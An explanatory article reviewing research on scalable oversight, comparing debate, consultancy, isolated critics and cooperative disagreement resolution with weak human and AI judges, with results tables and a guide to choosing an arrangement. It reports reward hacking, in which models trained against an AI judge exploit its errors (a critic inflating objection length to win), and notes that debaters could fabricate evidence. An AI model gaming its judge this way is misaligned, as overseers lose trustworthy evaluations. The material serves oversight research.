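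Human judges usually got a debate wrong because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations. In consultancy, judges most often erred because they failed to get the important quotation out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the judge doesn't have to do this, because the opponent has its own reason to produce the quotation.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Debate worked here largely because the debaters gave the judge evidence that the judge could have found by reading the story.

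Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, science and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When only the debaters had the source article, all but the weakest judge answered more accurately with debate than with neither the debate nor the article. Every judge did better still when it read the article itself.

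On text tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. It made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate, did not significantly change Gemini Pro 1.0's accuracy, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments gave it little new information. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

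The results from letting the model choose which answer to defend are more useful for everyday checking. In open consultancy, where the model had no opponent, judges accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, they rejected many more wrong answers, but also a few more right ones. Much like a critic, an opponent helps catch more errors but also causes some false alarms.

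### One critique or a full debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how much of any benefit from an opponent comes from the argument that follows its first objection. It used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from coloured grids. On both tasks, the judge could see the problem and the proposed answer.

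One model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer, so it never had to attack one it agreed with. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline, open consultancy, used the same proposer but no critic. The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying correct answers and for identifying incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly on this measure, even if most answers are correct.

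| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Right verdicts that the judge had checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
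| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The gains came mainly from the judge rejecting more wrong answers, without a similar increase in right answers rejected. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, so the figures depend partly on the prompt's wording.

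Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not it read the later rebuttals. When the critic wrote its opening statement, it had seen the problem and the proposed answer but not the proposer's speeches, so it was very close to an isolated critic. This result is the best evidence here that an isolated critic can replace a full debate on checkable tasks.

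Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps a judge only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to read. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

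In the successful pairings, the judge's accuracy ended up within three points of the critic's, so a user who trusts the critic could skip the judge. The judge is meant to guard against a critic that is mistaken or dishonest, but the experiment didn't include critics trying to deceive. A stronger reason to keep the judge is that it can run the critic's test, so the decision no longer depends on which model sounds more convincing.

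On the programming problems, giving the judge a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate, even though it used more computing. The benefit came from having a critic model assess the answer, rather than from giving the judge more arguments to read.

### Letting the models agree

Jiang and colleagues tried having the models cooperate instead of compete. In their method, disagreement resolution, two expert models start with different answers. On each turn, both look for the crux, the premise or step that causes their disagreement, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weak judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

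The comparison used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts had started with the right answer. In one condition, the experts argued without reading each other's arguments.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two independent experts | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
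| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average. But debate is a weak baseline here, since choosing between the two experts at random would have been right half the time. With the first pair, the judge did best when the experts never interacted. Always following the better expert in each pair would have averaged 64.6%, slightly more than any of the arrangements, but a user would first have to learn which expert is better.

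The judge's own ability also affected the result. In a separate comparison using only the GPT-4o and Claude pair, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that strong judges can learn from the conflict itself, while weak ones need the experts to settle it for them. Their simple model of the process makes the trade-off clear:

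accuracy ≈ share ending in agreement on the right answer + share still disagreeing × chance that the judge picks the right side

In debate the experts never agree, so the outcome depends on the judge. If a weak judge picks the right side half the time, cooperation does better whenever more than half of the discussions end in agreement on the right answer. With a judge who picks the right side 80% of the time, that share has to exceed 80%.

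Both experts can end up agreeing on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. When GPT-4o and Claude were the experts, they reached agreement on 365 of 367 questions, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their answer on 363 of those. Since the judge was right on only about 59% of the questions, roughly 40% of the discussions must have ended with both experts agreeing on a wrong answer, even though one of them had started with the right one. The judge then had little chance of detecting the error, because it no longer had the experts' disagreement as a warning.

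### Human judges and model judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge's existing beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, which someone who believes such aircraft never existed could easily get wrong. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in each debate.

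Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The difference is encouraging for debate, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. After hearing both sides, the judges still scored only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

Results for AI judges varied widely:

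| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of the larger models already knew the answers, so a debate could add little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks, which fits the 2024 experiments. Gemma lost almost 25 points, perhaps because it was too weak to spot the flaws in the arguments for the false statements. When the researchers prompted judges with a general belief that was right for half of them and wrong for the other half, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 7 and 10 points. The effect on AI judges is therefore mixed, and a user can't assume that a debate will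 help a particular model.

Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

Minority judges whose general belief was correct abandoned a right answer more often than minority judges whose general belief was wrong adopted a right answer. The opposite happened in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, where discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges in these panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement. For people, voting without discussion raised accuracy to 62.5% and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised it to 65.3%,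 but discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

### Bad objections, conformity and assigned positions

A rebuttal can expose a bad objection that would otherwise look convincing. Suppose a critic reviewing the server crash report objects that one site was crashing before it installed the new driver. The generator might reply that the site's clock had been a month slow, and point to the log entry that records the correction. An isolated critic may never have seen that entry. If the judge accepts the objection without asking for a reply, the report loses a correct conclusion.

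The judge can get this benefit without a full debate by asking the generator for evidence before ruling on an objection. Results from Elasky and colleagues suggest that further rounds would rarely change the verdict.

Isolating a critic prevents the conformity that rebuttals can encourage. When two models try to resolve a disagreement, one that starts with the right answer can abandon it after reading the other's argument. An isolated critic doesn't exchange arguments with another model, so its objection reaches the judge unchanged, though it may still be wrong.

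Debate guards against conformity differently, usually by requiring debaters to keep their positions. But an assigned opponent may then argue for a conclusion it would not draw from the evidence, so its disagreement is no more informative than a devil's advocate's. The judge therefore has to evaluate the argument itself, which a weak judge finds hard.

None of the three arrangements reliably exposes an error that all the models share. Two debaters built on the same model may make the same mistake, and then neither is likely to challenge it. Experiments tend not to reveal this weakness, because one side always defends the right answer when experimenters assign it to a debater or keep only questions that one expert answered correctly. With a real question, the right answer may not be among those proposed. A critic that looks for rival explanations without seeing the generator's answer has at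 least some chance of adding it.

### Claims that no test can settle

An isolated critic works best when someone can run a test, but many important claims can't be tested. No program can establish whether a contract covers a situation that no court has considered, whether a research plan is worth funding, or whether a policy balances privacy and safety fairly. The critic can check the facts behind such claims, but the judge then has to decide by weighing arguments.

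The case for debate is strongest when arguments are the only evidence left. A judge who has read only the critic's case is then in the same position as a judge in consultancy, with the critic as the consultant. The obvious protection is to hear the best reply. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes a related case for tasks with vague goals and outputs too complex for even an expert to judge directly. There, a debate can direct the judge to the particular assumption on which the two sides differ.

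The evidence for this is indirect, because researchers need known answers to measure whether a judge was right. Elasky and colleagues say their results may not carry over to less well-defined tasks. The stories that Khan and colleagues used are closer to such tasks, since no program could have answered the questions about them, but every story contained passages that supported the right answer. Debate about a purely evaluative question might only make the judge feel better informed.

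The other strong case for debate concerns training. A model trained to satisfy an AI judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. During debate training, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

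In the basic version, the judge read the model's solution and voted eight times on whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic first argued against the solution. The critic was the same model in a different role, and it saw the solution but not the reasoning behind it. The rewards were:

generator's reward = share of votes that accept the solution

critic's reward = 1 − generator's reward

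If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Without a critic, the judge accepted more solutions as training continued, while the share of correct ones fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and fell much less afterward. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

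Training also rewards the critic for convincing the judge that a correct solution is wrong. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room for careful explanation. They think players trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers limit what the players can do.

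With an even weaker judge, adding a rebuttal by the generator made up for the weakness. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add almost nothing, but they measured something different, single verdicts, and their critics were free to agree. A critic trained to win has a reason to raise bad objections, so a rebuttal probably has more to correct.

### Which arrangement suits which job

| Situation | Best choice | Why |
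| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone can run code, query data or check a source | Isolated critic, then the test | The result doesn't depend on who argues better |
| An expert will review the whole output anyway | Critic that assists the expert, ideally after a first reading without it | The critic finds flaws that the expert would miss |
| The judge can't read all the source material | Debate with verified quotations | Each side has a reason to find the passages that matter |
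| The judge could read the source but hasn't | Give the judge the source | Judges did better with the article than with a debate about it |
| The judge is a weak model and the critic is stronger | One critique that the judge has to check | Later rounds add cost and seldom change the verdict |
| The dispute is about interpretation or values, and the stakes are high | A short debate before a human judge | No test is available, and one side's case can mislead |
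| A developer is training a model without known answers | Debate, with limits on length | A critic can slow the exploitation of a weak judge |

For most everyday work, the sensible approach that takes the least effort is to start with one isolated critique and test whatever can be tested. If an important objection is still open, the generator can reply once, with evidence. A debate is worth the extra effort only if that reply leaves a real disagreement that no available test can resolve. Both debaters should then see all the evidence and be allowed to concede points. If several people are judging, they should vote before discussing the debate.
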